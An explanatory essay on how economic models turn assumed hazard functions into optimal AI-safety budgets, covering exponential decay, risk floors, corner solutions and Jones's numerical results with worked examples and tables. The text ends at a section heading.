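# How safety spending is assumed to reduce catastrophe risk in growth models: exponential, power-law, logistic and floor forms

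## How a hazard function turns safety spending into a budget

Some economists who study civilization-ending catastrophes treat safety as something a society can buy. In their models, a planner divides economic output between consumption today and work that lowers the chance of losing everything later. The size of the safety budget depends on a hazard function, an assumed rule that gives the risk of catastrophe for each level of safety spending. Data on the shape of this function for advanced AI are scarce, so modelers choose a form: exponential decay, a power law, an S-shaped (logistic) curve, or a curve that levels off at a floor of risk that spending cannot remove. Two forms that give the same risk today can still lead to very different budgets.

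The planner in these models gives up consumption for safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) contrasts this with models of AI developers, who give up speed.

### Hazard, cumulative hazard and survival

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. At a hazard rate of 0.2% a year, the chance of catastrophe in the coming month is about 0.2% divided by 12, or 0.017%. Multiplying the rate by the length of time in this way works only for short periods. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how to pace AI development, also distinguishes the hazard rate $\lambda$ from a monthly probability, and gives the probability over a short interval $dt$ as about $\lambda\,dt$.

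The cumulative hazard is the hazard rate added up over time. Ten years at 0.2% a year give a total of 0.02. Five years at 0.3% followed by five at 0.1% give the same total, so the chance of getting through the decade without a catastrophe is also the same.

That chance is the survival probability. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, derive it from the observation that a catastrophe can only strike a world that is still standing. If $S$ is the probability of having survived so far and $\delta$ the hazard rate, $S$ shrinks at the rate $\delta S$, and the solution is

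$$S = e^{-H},$$

where $H$ is the cumulative hazard (they call it cumulative risk). With $H = 0.02$ the survival probability is $e^{-0.02}$, or 98.02%, which leaves a 1.98% chance of catastrophe. At this size the cumulative hazard and the probability are nearly the same number, but they part company as the danger grows. A worked figure in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) is a cumulative hazard of $\ln 4$, about 1.39. No probability can exceed 1, and this one doesn't: survival is one in four, so the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

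### The planner's problem

The plainest version of the budget question has a single danger at a single date. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers a period of perhaps five or ten years with a one-time extinction risk at its end. A representative person has income $y$, spends $x$ of it on safety and consumes the rest, $c = y - x$. The risk is $\delta(x)$, which falls as $x$ rises. Here $\delta$ stands for the probability over the whole period and no longer for a rate per year, a harmless switch when the risk is a percent or two. The person chooses $x$ to maximize

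$$u(c) + (1-\delta(x))\,\beta V.$$

In this expression, $u$ is utility (a measure of well-being), $V$ is the utility of the rest of the person's life if the catastrophe does not happen, and $\beta$ discounts $V$ because it lies in the future. Jones's baseline is selfish in that $V$ covers only people now alive. He allows for future generations by adding a term to $V$, which leaves the algebra unchanged.

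Now let the person spend one more dollar. Consumption falls by a dollar, which costs $u'(c)$, the utility of the last dollar consumed. The risk falls by $-\delta'(x)$, the steepness of the hazard function at that point, and each unit of risk removed is worth $\beta V$. If the gain is larger than the cost, the dollar was worth spending and the next one deserves a look. Spending should stop where the two are equal:

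$$u'(c) = -\delta'(x)\,\beta V.$$

At the optimal budget, the marginal value of safety spending (the fall in expected loss that one more dollar buys) must equal one dollar. Economists call this a first-order condition.

Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a set of slides whose date is earlier than that of the paper they discuss, rewrites the condition in a form that is easier to picture:

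$$-\delta'(x) = \frac{1}{\text{VSL}}.$$

The value of a statistical life (VSL) adds up the small amounts that people would pay to avoid small risks of death. It does not put a price on any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to avoid one expected death, so their VSL is $10 million. US agencies use figures of about that size when they write safety rules. In Lashkari's version, a VSL of $10 million means that each person should keep paying until the last dollar lowers the risk of death by only one in ten million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than the roughly $85,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year.

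This number may not apply to extinction. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, points out that the calculation adds up individual losses to value the loss of everyone, and that agencies normally use the figure for car and aircraft safety, where extinction is not at stake. She uses asteroid defense as a test case. By her rough estimate, the United States spent $3 billion to lower the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out its population by 1.2 in 100,000. For 340 million people, that is about 4,100 expected deaths avoided at about $0.75 million each, a tenth of Jones's benchmark of $7.5 million for a death ten years ahead. Inferring society's preferences from past spending also requires an assumption about the shape of the curve. Chevalier assumes constant returns, meaning that every dollar bought the same reduction in risk. With diminishing returns, the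 last dollar bought less than the average one, so the same budget would be consistent with a higher value of life.

### The elasticity version and a rough sum

Few people have a feel for the slope of a hazard function. It is easier to guess at percentages, and Jones rewrites the condition accordingly. Define the local elasticity as the percentage fall in risk from one percent more spending, measured at a given level of spending:

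$$\eta(x) = -\frac{\delta'(x)\,x}{\delta(x)}.$$

The slope $-\delta'(x)$ is then $\eta\,\delta/x$. Put that into the first-order condition, multiply both sides by $x$ and divide by $u'(c)\,c$. The left side becomes $x/c$, safety spending relative to consumption. With $s$ for the share of income that goes to safety, this is $s/(1-s)$, and

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta(x)\times\delta(x)\times\frac{\beta V}{u'(c)\,c}.$$

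The share spent on safety is the product of how responsive the risk is to spending, how much risk remains, and the value of the rest of life relative to consumption.

Jones fills in each with what he regards as a low number. He thinks it plausible that one percent more spending would cut the risk by at least 0.01%, an elasticity of 0.01. He takes the risk to be 1%. A life worth $10 million, against US consumption of $56,000 per person in 2023, gives a ratio of about 180. Then

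$$0.01 \times 1\% \times 180 = 1.8\%.$$

The elasticity is the least well supported of these inputs. There is a literature on the value of life and surveys on the risk, but the elasticity of 0.01 rests on Jones's judgment of what is plausible, and Lashkari put two question marks over the step where it enters. The result is proportional to the elasticity, so an elasticity of 0.001 would give 0.18%, and 0.1 would give 18%.

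The 180 is the value of a life relative to one year of consumption, but the spending continues for the whole period. Lashkari's form of the rule, which is in dollars, shows how large the difference is. An elasticity of 0.01 times $100,000 is $1,000 per person in total. If that total has to cover ten years, it comes to $100 a year, or about 0.18% of annual consumption. Jones states the result as 1.8% of GDP and does not divide by the length of the period.

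### One example for all the curves

To make hazard functions easier to compare, we measure spending in percent of GDP per year for ten years, so a budget of 1 means 1% of GDP in each of ten years. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year, based on the figure in Gilson (2026), a Stanford business school article about Jones's work. We assume a catastrophe costs 100 years of GDP, a round number a little below the 120 years of consumption that Jones calculates after accounting for discounting and for people having fewer years left to live ten years from now. A hundred years of GDP is 10,000% of one year's GDP, or 1,000 on this scale when spread over ten years.

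Expected loss is the probability of catastrophe times the monetary value of what it would destroy. A 2% risk is therefore an expected loss of 20, equal to giving up a fifth of GDP every year for a decade.

Costs count linearly: the tenth unit of spending hurts exactly as much as the first. The planner then wants the smallest total of spending and expected loss, $x + 1000\,\delta(x)$, and the first-order condition shrinks to

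$$-1000\,\delta'(x) = 1.$$

At the best budget, one more unit of spending removes a tenth of a percentage point of risk, just enough to pay for itself. Multiplying this condition by $x$ gives $x = \eta(x) \times 1000\,\delta(x)$, so spending equals the elasticity $\eta(x)$ times the remaining expected loss, $1000\,\delta(x)$.

Treating the welfare loss as linear in spending is a simplification that favors large budgets. With a curved utility function, each additional dollar given up hurts more than the one before, because the person giving it up is already poorer. Under the utility function Jones uses, the welfare loss from the last dollar is about 2% larger than from the first when the budget is 1% of income, 23% larger when it is 10%, and 56% larger when it is 20%. Compared with a linear loss, such a function hardly changes small budgets but lowers large ones.

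### Why the rule needs a whole curve

The elasticity rule uses the elasticity and risk at the best budget, and current spending is not at that level. Multiplying today's elasticity by today's risk therefore doesn't give the best budget. Jones acknowledges this limitation in his own rough calculation, which leaves out how elasticity, risk and consumption change as spending changes.

A case in the units above shows how badly the shortcut can go. Suppose society spends 0.01, the risk is 2%, and at this point another full unit of spending would remove risk at the rate of one percentage point per unit. The elasticity is $0.01 \times 0.01 / 0.02$, or 0.005, which looks dismal. The shortcut gives $0.005 \times 20 = 0.1$. Yet the marginal value of spending is 10, so each extra unit of money buys ten times what it costs, and stopping at 0.1 makes no sense if that is still true there. Repeat the sum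 at a budget of 0.1, with the slope unchanged, and the answer is 1. Repeat it at 1 and the answer is 10. The elasticity was low because spending was low. (For any hazard function with a finite slope at zero, the elasticity goes to zero as spending does, however good the first dollars are.)

The planner stops raising spending when the curve flattens, but an observation at a spending level of 0.01 doesn't show where that happens. The planner has to extrapolate from a reference spending, the level at which risk and elasticity are treated as known, to a level that may be hundreds of times higher. This is roughly the situation for AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe current spending on AI safety as close to zero percent of world GDP, citing an estimate of about $50 million for 2020. The distance matters even in a model with a known hazard function. Jones's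 small-budget approximation to his own equations gives spending of 40% of GDP, while solving them in full gives 15.8%.

### When the best budget is zero

The first-order condition applies when the best budget lies between the smallest and largest possible amounts. The best budget can also be at one of these limits, usually zero here, which economists call a corner solution. If the first dollar of safety spending is worth less than a dollar, and later dollars are worth less still, the planner should spend nothing. In Jones's notation, this happens when $u'(y) > -\delta'(0)\,\beta V$. In the example, it happens when the first unit of spending reduces risk by less than 0.1 percentage points. A society facing a 2% risk, with an expected loss of 20, should still spend nothing if the first unit would reduce risk by only 0.05 percentage points, because that reduction is worth 0.5 and costs 1.

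Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the other inputs, and the best budget was zero in about a third of them. According to Gilson, these are cases where the risk is negligible or safety efforts would not work.

The elasticity version of the rule can't identify cases where the optimal spending is zero. At zero spending, both sides of the rule equal zero for every hazard function with a finite slope, so the rule holds whether or not zero is optimal. The slope at zero has to be checked instead, and it is enough to decide the question only if returns diminish from the start. If the first dollars reduce risk less than later ones, a large program can be worth its cost even when the first dollar is not worth spending on its own.

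### Pricing the removal of risk without a curve

Some of the highest figures in this literature come from calculations with no hazard function for safety spending. Growiec and Prettner ask what share of consumption a benevolent planner would give up every year from now on to eliminate the risk from AI. In the April 2026 revision, their low-risk case combines two dangers of 1% each: immediate extinction from an AI with the wrong goals, and extinction after 50 years from an AI that began well but cannot be corrected. With logarithmic utility, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption a year to remove both. The two dangers together come to almost 2%, so summarizing this result as "at least 10% at a 1% risk" is slightly inaccurate.

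Under logarithmic utility, giving up a fraction $f$ of consumption every year lowers each year's utility by $-\ln(1-f)$. A 1% chance of immediate extinction lowers expected utility by 1% of the utility of a safe future. For 5% growth and a 5% discount rate, the published results imply that a safe future averages about 11.8 units of utility a year, with early years weighted more heavily. One percent of that is 0.118, which equals the loss from giving up about 11% of consumption every year. When the danger is delayed rather than immediate, the figure is 12%, the lowest entry in the published table. It rises to 25% with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, and exceeds 98% for a very patient planner who expects 40% growth.

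The paper also uses hazard rates elsewhere. In one scenario, the chance of extinction rises with consumption but does not depend on safety spending, so the scenario cannot be used to derive a safety budget. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, by contrast, a planner can give up consumption each year to lower the hazard rate while technology keeps growing.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world underinvests in AI safety on a colossal scale. Their figures show that a great deal is at stake, which is necessary for that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because a planner willing to pay 12% of consumption for certain safety might not be able to buy it. In the example with a 2% risk, the answer to their question is 20 whatever the hazard function looks like, but the best budget could be 15, 2 or nothing, depending on how much risk each unit of spending removes.

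## Exponential decay of risk with spending

The simplest assumption about what a unit of spending buys is that every unit removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. If $p_0$ is the risk with no safety spending at all, this gives

$$p(x) = p_0\,e^{-kx}.$$

The constant $k$ is the effectiveness of spending. Each unit of spending removes a share $1 - e^{-k}$ of the remaining risk, which is 63% at $k = 1$. When $k$ is small, the share is roughly $k$ itself, so it is about 5% at $k = 0.05$. In the running example, a unit is 1% of GDP a year for ten years and the risk starts at 2%. With $k = 1$, the risk is 0.74% after one unit, 0.27% after two and 0.10% after three. The first unit removes 1.26 percentage points and the third only 0.17. This is the diminishing return that matters for the budget, even though each unit removes the same 63% of the remaining risk.

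The slope of this curve is $-p'(x) = k\,p(x)$, and the local elasticity is therefore

$$\eta(x) = \frac{k\,p(x)\,x}{p(x)} = kx.$$

The percentage fall in risk from a 1% increase in spending is proportional to the amount already spent. With a decay rate of $k = 1$, a 1% increase lowers risk by 0.01% at a budget of 0.01 and by 3% at a budget of 3. Doubling the smaller budget removes 1% of the remaining risk, while doubling the larger one removes 95%.

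The exponential form implies that if safety spending were three hundred times today's level, a 1% increase in it would reduce risk by about three hundred times the percentage it does today. This is a strong assumption, and observations at small budgets can't confirm it, because over a short enough range any smooth curve with the same starting risk and slope looks about the same.

### Independent safeguards

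Redundancy gives one reason to expect this shape. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if every one of $n$ safeguards fails, each fails with probability $b$, and the failures are independent. Then the safeguards multiply the risk by $b^n$. If each one costs $c$ units, a budget of $x$ buys $x/c$ of them, and

$$p(x) = p_0\,b^{x/c} = p_0\,e^{-kx}, \qquad k = \frac{\ln(1/b)}{c}.$$

An effectiveness of 1 could therefore describe safeguards that each cost 0.69% of GDP and fail half the time, or safeguards that each cost 2.3% of GDP and fail one time in ten.

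Multiplying independent failure probabilities reduces risk quickly. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 to a stack of techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the weaker techniques fail independently, two of them match the single better one, and ten reduce the chance of failure to the paper's figure of one in ten billion.

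In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner build the same idea into a whole economy. Output is $A$, and a share $s$ of it goes to safety goods, so that $H = As$ is the output of safety goods and $C = A(1-s)$ is consumption. Each unit of consumption is a danger of its own, with hazard rate $\bar\delta$ if nobody guards it. Since the safeguards have to cover all of consumption, each unit gets $H/C$ of them, and each safeguard multiplies that unit's hazard rate by $b$. The hazard rates of the $C$ units add up to $C\,\bar\delta\,b^{H/C}$. Substituting for $C$ and $H$ gives

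$$\delta = \bar\delta A(1-s)\,e^{-\kappa s/(1-s)}, \qquad \kappa = \ln(1/b).$$

The exponent depends on safety output per unit of consumption, $s/(1-s)$, rather than on total safety spending. If the economy doubles and the safety share $s$ stays the same, each unit of consumption is as well protected as before, but there are twice as many units, so the hazard rate doubles. Raising $s$ lowers the hazard rate both by increasing the protection per unit and by reducing consumption.

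For small budgets, the redundancy function differs only slightly from the plain exponential. With $\kappa = 100$, which corresponds to $k = 1$ per percent of GDP, a safety share of 3% leaves 4.4% of the original hazard rate, compared with 5.0% under the plain exponential. At a share of 50%, the ratio $s/(1-s)$ is twice the share itself, and the redundancy function falls much faster than the plain exponential.

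The exponential form also requires a smaller sacrifice of consumption than the hazard function in the main part of the paper, which is proportional to $(1-s)^\beta$. With $\beta = 2$, the value in the paper's simulation, a thousandfold cut in the hazard rate means consuming only about 3% of what the economy could produce. Under the exponential form, if each safeguard fails one time in ten, three safety goods per unit of consumption achieve the same cut and leave a quarter of output for consumption.

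In both versions, the first dollar spent on safety has a finite value, so the planner in the growth model spends nothing while society is poor. The hazard rate rises with output until that first dollar is worth spending.

### When later safeguards do less

If the safeguards don't fail independently, the risk is still a product, $p_0 \times b_1 \times b_2 \times b_3$ and so on, but $b_2$ is now the chance that the second safeguard fails when the first has already failed. The exponential form requires each dollar to cut risk by the same proportion, however many safeguards have already failed.

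Safeguards that share a weakness do not meet this requirement. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the risk that both fail is 1%. If the second fails half the time when the first has failed, that risk is 5%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a software pipeline with this problem, in which similar AI models write, defend and test the code and tend to miss the same flaws.

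Even when every failure is independent, risk may not fall exponentially with spending, because a sensible planner buys the cheapest protection first. Suppose the decay rate $k$ is 2 for the first unit of spending, 1 for the second and 0.5 for the third. After three units, 3.0% of the risk remains, about twelve times the 0.25% that someone would predict by extrapolating from the first unit alone. On a logarithmic scale, exponential decay is a straight line, but here the line flattens as the cheap measures run out.

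### Dikes, where the curve came from data

In flood protection, engineers could fit the exponential to historical records. After the flood of February 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, the government set up a committee, and the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam advised it on how high to build the dikes. *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956) calculates that height, drawing on earlier work by the engineer Wemelsfelder. He had plotted the frequency of high tides at Hook of Holland from 1888 to 1937 on logarithmic paper, and the points lay very close to a straight line. C. J. van der Ham of the Meteorological Institute later selected a group of storms that had followed similar paths, and the Centre estimated from them that every extra 25 cm of dike height halves the chance that the sea will rise above the dike.

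Each step of heightening removes the same fraction of the remaining flood risk because of the distribution of storms, not because of redundancy.

Even here, the line was least reliable for the highest floods, which mattered most. It tended to understate the risk of these floods, so the Centre studied those storms separately. Van Dantzig conceded that there was no reason to expect the extrapolation to hold in the long run. He used it because the reliable data went back only to 1888 and the alternatives he tried fitted no better.

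Risk that falls exponentially with a dike's height does not necessarily fall exponentially with spending. A higher dike needs a broader base, so each extra meter costs more. Van Dantzig could treat the cost per meter as constant only because it was nearly constant over the range of heights he needed. Similarly, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the hazard rate falls exponentially with safety knowledge, but each addition of computing power yields less knowledge than the last.

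### The best budget

In the running example the planner minimizes $x + E e^{-kx}$, where $E = 1000\,p_0$ is the expected loss before any spending. One more unit costs 1 and removes expected loss at the rate $kEe^{-kx}$. The two are equal at

$$x^* = \frac{\ln(kE)}{k}.$$

With $E = 20$ and $k = 1$, the budget is $\ln 20$, or 3.0% of GDP a year for ten years. This spending cuts the probability of catastrophe to one twentieth of its original level, from 2% to 0.1%. Spending and the remaining expected loss total 4.0, compared with 20 without the program.

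If $kE$ is below 1, the logarithm is negative and the best budget is zero, a corner solution. With an expected loss of 20, this happens when effectiveness is below 0.05. Jones uses the same test, comparing the product of effectiveness and removable expected loss with 1.

Van Dantzig's rule for the dikes is this formula in other units. If each meter of height lowers the log of the flood probability by $\alpha$ and costs $c$ guilders, the effectiveness of a guilder is $k = \alpha/c$, and the best heightening is

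$$X = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{\alpha E}{c}.$$

Here $E$ is the present value of all future flood losses if the dikes stay as they are. His most cautious inputs include 10 billion guilders of property at stake, a 0.38% annual chance of flooding with dikes 4.25 meters high, a net interest rate of 2% and a cost of 42 million guilders per meter of added height. With these inputs, $E$ is 1.9 billion guilders, and the formula gives a height increase of 1.8 meters when $\alpha = 2.6$. His fuller model, which also accounts for sinking land, gives a total height of 6.73 meters when every constant takes its worst value, but he considered about 6 meters safe enough.

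At the best budget, the remaining expected loss is always $1/k$, however large it was initially. In the example, raising the starting risk tenfold, from 2% to 20%, less than doubles the best budget, from 3.0 to 5.3, and the remaining risk is 0.1% in both cases.

The same property matters when the economy grows. In Van Dantzig's solution, each investment returns the flood probability to the same level. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009), by CPB, the Dutch government's bureau for economic analysis, points out that with growth the expected yearly loss should be held steady instead, which under some conditions means keeping it within a constant interval. The flood probability therefore has to fall as the land behind the dike becomes more valuable.

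The best budget also depends heavily on the reference spending. Jones guesses that the elasticity is 0.01 but doesn't specify the level of spending at which it holds. If it holds at a budget of 0.01, then $k$ is 1 and the best budget is 3.0. If it holds at a budget of 1, then $k$ is 0.01, $kE$ is about 0.2, and the best budget is zero.

### Why better safety work can need less money

One might expect the budget to grow as safety work becomes more effective. It does at first, and then it shrinks. These are the values for an expected loss of 20:

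| Effectiveness $k$ | Best budget (% of GDP a year) | Probability of catastrophe that remains | Budget plus remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 2.00% | 20.0 |
| 0.06 | 3.0 | 1.67% | 19.7 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 1.00% | 16.9 |
| 0.136 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 14.7 |
| 0.3 | 6.0 | 0.33% | 9.3 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.10% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.03% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.6 |

Spending $1/k$ percent of GDP a year divides the risk by $e$, about 2.72, and the planner buys $\ln(kE)$ of these reductions. At $k = 0.1$, each reduction costs 10% of GDP a year and the planner buys 0.69 of one. At $k = 1$, each costs 1% and the planner buys three. At $k = 10$, each costs 0.1% and the planner buys 5.3.

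Let $k$ be the effectiveness of spending and $E$ the expected loss, and let one cut reduce risk to 37% ($1/e$) of its previous level. A higher $k$ lowers the price of each cut and increases the number worth buying, which is $\ln(kE)$. A 1% increase in $k$ lowers the price by about 1% and adds about 0.01 to the number of cuts. Total spending therefore rises with $k$ while the planner is buying less than one cut, because 0.01 is then more than 1% of the number, and falls after that. It peaks at exactly one cut, where $\ln(kE) = 1$ and so $kE = e$. For an expected loss of 20, the peak budget is 7.4, at an effectiveness of 0.136, and 37% of the risk remains.

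In Jones's numerical results, the best budget also rises and then falls as effectiveness increases. It is 7.2% of GDP when his measure of effectiveness is 0.2, 15.8% at 0.5 and 12.5% at 0.8.

A budget of 3% of GDP can therefore be optimal for two different reasons. At $k = 0.06$, safety work is barely worth funding, and spending 3% of GDP lowers the risk from 2% to 1.67%. At $k = 1$, safety work is so effective that 3% is enough to remove nearly all of the risk. Evidence that safety research is less productive than hoped would lower the optimal budget in the first case and raise it in the second.

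Using up cheap measures can also raise or lower the best budget. If effectiveness stayed at 2 throughout, the best budget would be 1.8. In the earlier case, where effectiveness falls from 2 to 1 after the first unit and to 0.5 after the second, the best budget is 2.0, because the planner has to spend more to reduce the remaining risk. If effectiveness fell from 2 to 0.1 after the first unit, the planner would stop at 1.0 and accept an expected loss of 2.7, because further spending would cost more than the loss it prevented.

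## Adding a floor of risk that spending cannot remove

With a plain exponential, enough money brings the risk as close to zero as anyone likes. Jones drops that assumption. He splits the initial risk $\delta_0$ into a removable share $\phi$ and a remainder that no amount of spending touches:

$$\delta(x) = (1-\phi)\,\delta_0 + \phi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha N x}.$$

Only the second term shrinks as spending rises. With no spending the risk is $\delta_0$, and with unlimited spending it is $(1-\phi)\delta_0$, the risk floor. $N$ is the number of people and $x$ is what each of them spends. The product $\alpha N$ has the same role as the effectiveness, $k$, in the plain exponential.

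Hardly anyone has an opinion about $\alpha$, so Jones replaces it with a question that people can at least picture: if society spent a whole year's GDP on safety, what share of the removable risk would disappear? He calls this share $\xi$. Since $x$ is a share of income over the whole period of $T$ years, one year's GDP is $x = 1/T$. Setting $e^{-\alpha N/T}$ equal to $1-\xi$ gives

$$\alpha N = -T\ln(1-\xi).$$

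Jones's baseline has a 1% risk, a ten-year period, and both $\phi$ and $\xi$ at 0.5. Spending can then remove at most half of the risk, and a year's GDP removes half of that, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones says in slides from August 2025. A second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending would lower it below 0.5%. In the units of the running example, his baseline effectiveness is $k = 0.069$.

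### Where a floor could come from

Jones offers no argument for a floor. He sets $\phi$ at 0.5 and later lets it range from 0 to 1. But reasons for a floor are easy to think of.

Safeguards may share a weakness. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when one event disables several protections at once, as when a flood drowns both a pump and its backup. Let $q$ be the chance that a shared flaw defeats every safeguard, and suppose that otherwise each one fails independently with probability $b$. With $n$ safeguards the risk is

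$$p_0\left[\,q + (1-q)\,b^n\right],$$

which is Jones's function with $\phi = 1-q$. Take $b = 0.1$ and $q = 0.01$. A single safeguard fails 10.9% of the time instead of 10%, a difference that few tests would pick up. Ten safeguards fail together 1% of the time. Without the shared flaw they would fail together once in ten billion. An eleventh safeguard of the same sort would be almost worthless.

This floor holds only while the money goes to more safeguards of the same kind. Spending some of it on finding the shared flaw, or on safeguards that work on a different principle, would also lower $q$. So any estimate of $\phi$ applies only to a particular kind of spending.

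Safety spending may also fail to reach the people who create the danger. In his interview with Gilson, Jones asks whether anyone could be sure that nobody would press the nuclear button if eight billion people had access to it. A government can pay for safer AI at home and still face the risk from systems built elsewhere. Chevalier suspects that if the United States accepted costly limits on AI development, countries with more to gain from quick growth might respond by taking more risk, which would increase the danger that American spending can't reduce. The floor also depends on who is spending, because all governments acting together could remove risks that one government alone could not.

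The same formula describes doubt about whether safety work helps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that spending lowers the risk exponentially and a 50% chance that it does nothing. The expected risk is then half of $p_0$ plus half of $p_0e^{-kx}$, which is Jones's function with $\phi = 0.5$, although neither possibility alone has a floor at half of $p_0$. A planner who has to commit the whole budget in advance should treat this doubt the same way as a floor. A planner who can watch the results and stop early can do better, but the formula leaves out that option.

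### What a floor does to the best budget

In the running example the planner now minimizes

$$x + (1-\phi)E + \phi E\,e^{-kx},$$

where $E$ is the expected loss before any spending. The middle term is a constant, so it has no effect on the choice of $x$. The best budget is the one for the plain exponential with only the removable loss counted:

$$x^* = \frac{\ln(k\phi E)}{k}.$$

With $E = 20$ and $k = 1$, a floor at half the initial risk lowers the best budget by only about a quarter, from 3.0 to 2.3, but leaves society far worse off. The remaining probability of catastrophe rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, and spending plus remaining expected loss rises from 4.0 to 13.3. With $k = 0.1$, the same floor lowers the best budget from 6.9 to zero, because $k\phi E$ is exactly 1.

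A higher estimate of the total risk is therefore not by itself a reason to spend more. If new evidence raised the risk from 2% to 5%, and spending could remove none of the extra three percentage points, the best budget would not change. Surveys that ask experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe do not usually separate the risk that spending can remove from the risk that it cannot.

### Jones's results

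Jones solves the model numerically, changing one input at a time and leaving the others at the baseline. These are the cases that vary the hazard function:

| Case | Best budget (% of GDP a year) | Risk that remains | Share of removable risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline ($\phi = 0.5$, $\xi = 0.5$) | 15.8 | 0.67% | 67% |
| Less is removable ($\phi = 0.2$) | 5.9 | 0.93% | 33% |
| More is removable ($\phi = 0.8$) | 20.8 | 0.39% | 76% |
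| Spending is weaker ($\xi = 0.2$) | 7.2 | 0.93% | 15% |
| Spending is stronger ($\xi = 0.8$) | 12.5 | 0.57% | 87% |

The budget always rises with $\phi$, the removable share of the risk, because $\phi$ appears only inside the logarithm in the formula for $x^*$, where it increases the amount of risk worth removing. As $\xi$ increases, the budget rises and then falls, as it does with effectiveness in the plain exponential form.

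In Jones's equation for the best budget, the removable share $\phi$, the initial risk and the value of life appear only as a product, so halving any one of them has the same effect. Halving the risk to 0.5% gives a budget of 8.3%, and so does halving the value of a life to $5 million.

A floor also caps the local elasticity, which grows without limit under the plain exponential. With a floor, the elasticity rises at first and then falls back toward zero, because eventually almost all the remaining risk is the part that spending cannot remove. For $\phi = 0.5$, by our calculation, it never exceeds 0.28, and at Jones's baseline budget it is 0.275, far above the 0.01 in his rough calculation. In slides from July 2025, Jones used 0.1 instead, with a risk ten times smaller, so the answer stayed at 1.8% of GDP. By August he had returned to 0.01.

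### Mistaking a floor for weak spending

Two rows of the table leave the same 0.93% risk, for different reasons. When $\phi$ is 0.2, spending reduces the removable risk at the baseline rate, but most of the risk is not removable. When $\xi$ is 0.2, half of the risk is removable, but spending reduces it slowly.

The investment newsletter post *preventing the terminator scenario* mixes up two cases in Jones's model. It presents the 5.9% budget as the answer for safety measures that are less effective and reduce the risk by 20% instead of half. In the model, 5.9% is the budget when unlimited spending could remove only 20% of the risk, and that budget lowers the risk by about 7%. When spending is less effective, the budget is 7.2%.

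The remedies also differ. Better research methods would help greatly where spending has a weak effect, and could eventually bring the risk close to 0.5%. In the case with the high floor, they could never bring it below 0.8%. Lowering it further would require changing which risks spending can reduce, for example through an international agreement or a different kind of safeguard.

Early results can't tell the two apart. At zero spending the slope of Jones's function is

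$$-\delta'(0) = \phi\,\alpha N\,\delta_0,$$

so only the product of the removable share and effectiveness matters. A low floor with weak spending can start off exactly like a high floor with strong spending. In the running example, with an initial risk of 2%, let one curve have $\phi = 0.8$ and $k = 0.25$ and the other $\phi = 0.2$ and $k = 1$. The product is 0.2 for both.

| Spending (% of GDP a year) | Risk with a low floor and weak spending | Risk with a high floor and strong spending |
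|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 0.1 | 1.96% | 1.96% |
| 1 | 1.65% | 1.75% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 1.60% |
| 10 | 0.53% | 1.60% |

At a budget of 0.01, the two risks differ by less than 0.00002 percentage points, which no study could detect. On both curves, the first money spent reduces expected loss by 4 for every 1 spent, so the planner should certainly spend something. But the best budget is about four times as large with the low floor (5.5) as with the high one (1.4). Experience with small programs can therefore show whether to start spending, but not how much to spend in total.

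### Why a third of Jones's simulations give zero

Jones makes 10 million random draws, choosing each parameter uniformly from a range. The initial risk ranges from 0 to 2%, $\phi$ from 0 to 1, $\xi$ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. The best budget averages 8.1% of GDP across the draws. It is zero in 33.1% of them and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%.

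The zeros are corner solutions, and Jones tests for them with a product:

$$\xi\,T \times \text{WTP} < 1.$$

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the expected value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, as a fraction of one year's GDP. At the baseline it is 0.6, and the product is $0.5 \times 10 \times 0.6 = 3$. If $\phi$ or $\xi$ were a fifth as large, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. An initial risk of 0.1% would also make the best budget zero. The product is an approximation; with the exact logarithm, the budget reaches zero when $\phi$ falls below about 0.12 or $\xi$ below about 0.15.

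Such draws are common because the removable risk is the product of two random numbers, $\phi$ and $\delta_0$. Its average is 0.5%, as in the baseline, but such products cluster at low values, and half of the draws are below 0.37%. When Jones lets the initial risk go as high as 10%, the share of draws with a zero budget falls to 12.8% and the mean budget rises to 20.7%. When he keeps the lower initial risk but adds the welfare of one future generation, the zero share is 15.0% and the mean budget is 18.4%.

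Only 1.8% of draws give a best budget above zero but below 1% of GDP. Once the first dollar is worth spending, the best budget rises quickly. It is close to zero at a removable share of 0.12 and reaches 5.9% of GDP at a share of 0.2.

The mean of 8.1% averages the best budgets of planners who each know which draw applies to them, but a real planner doesn't know this. In the running example with $k = 1$, consider again a planner who thinks safety work has an even chance of being useless. The best budget is 3.0 if the work helps and zero if it doesn't, for an average of 1.5. But the best single budget for a planner who doesn't know whether it helps is 2.3, the same as for a floor at half the risk. The average is too low in this case, and with other inputs it can be too high.

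### A problem with the units

Jones's budgets look too large for what they buy. The calculations in this part are ours, not his.

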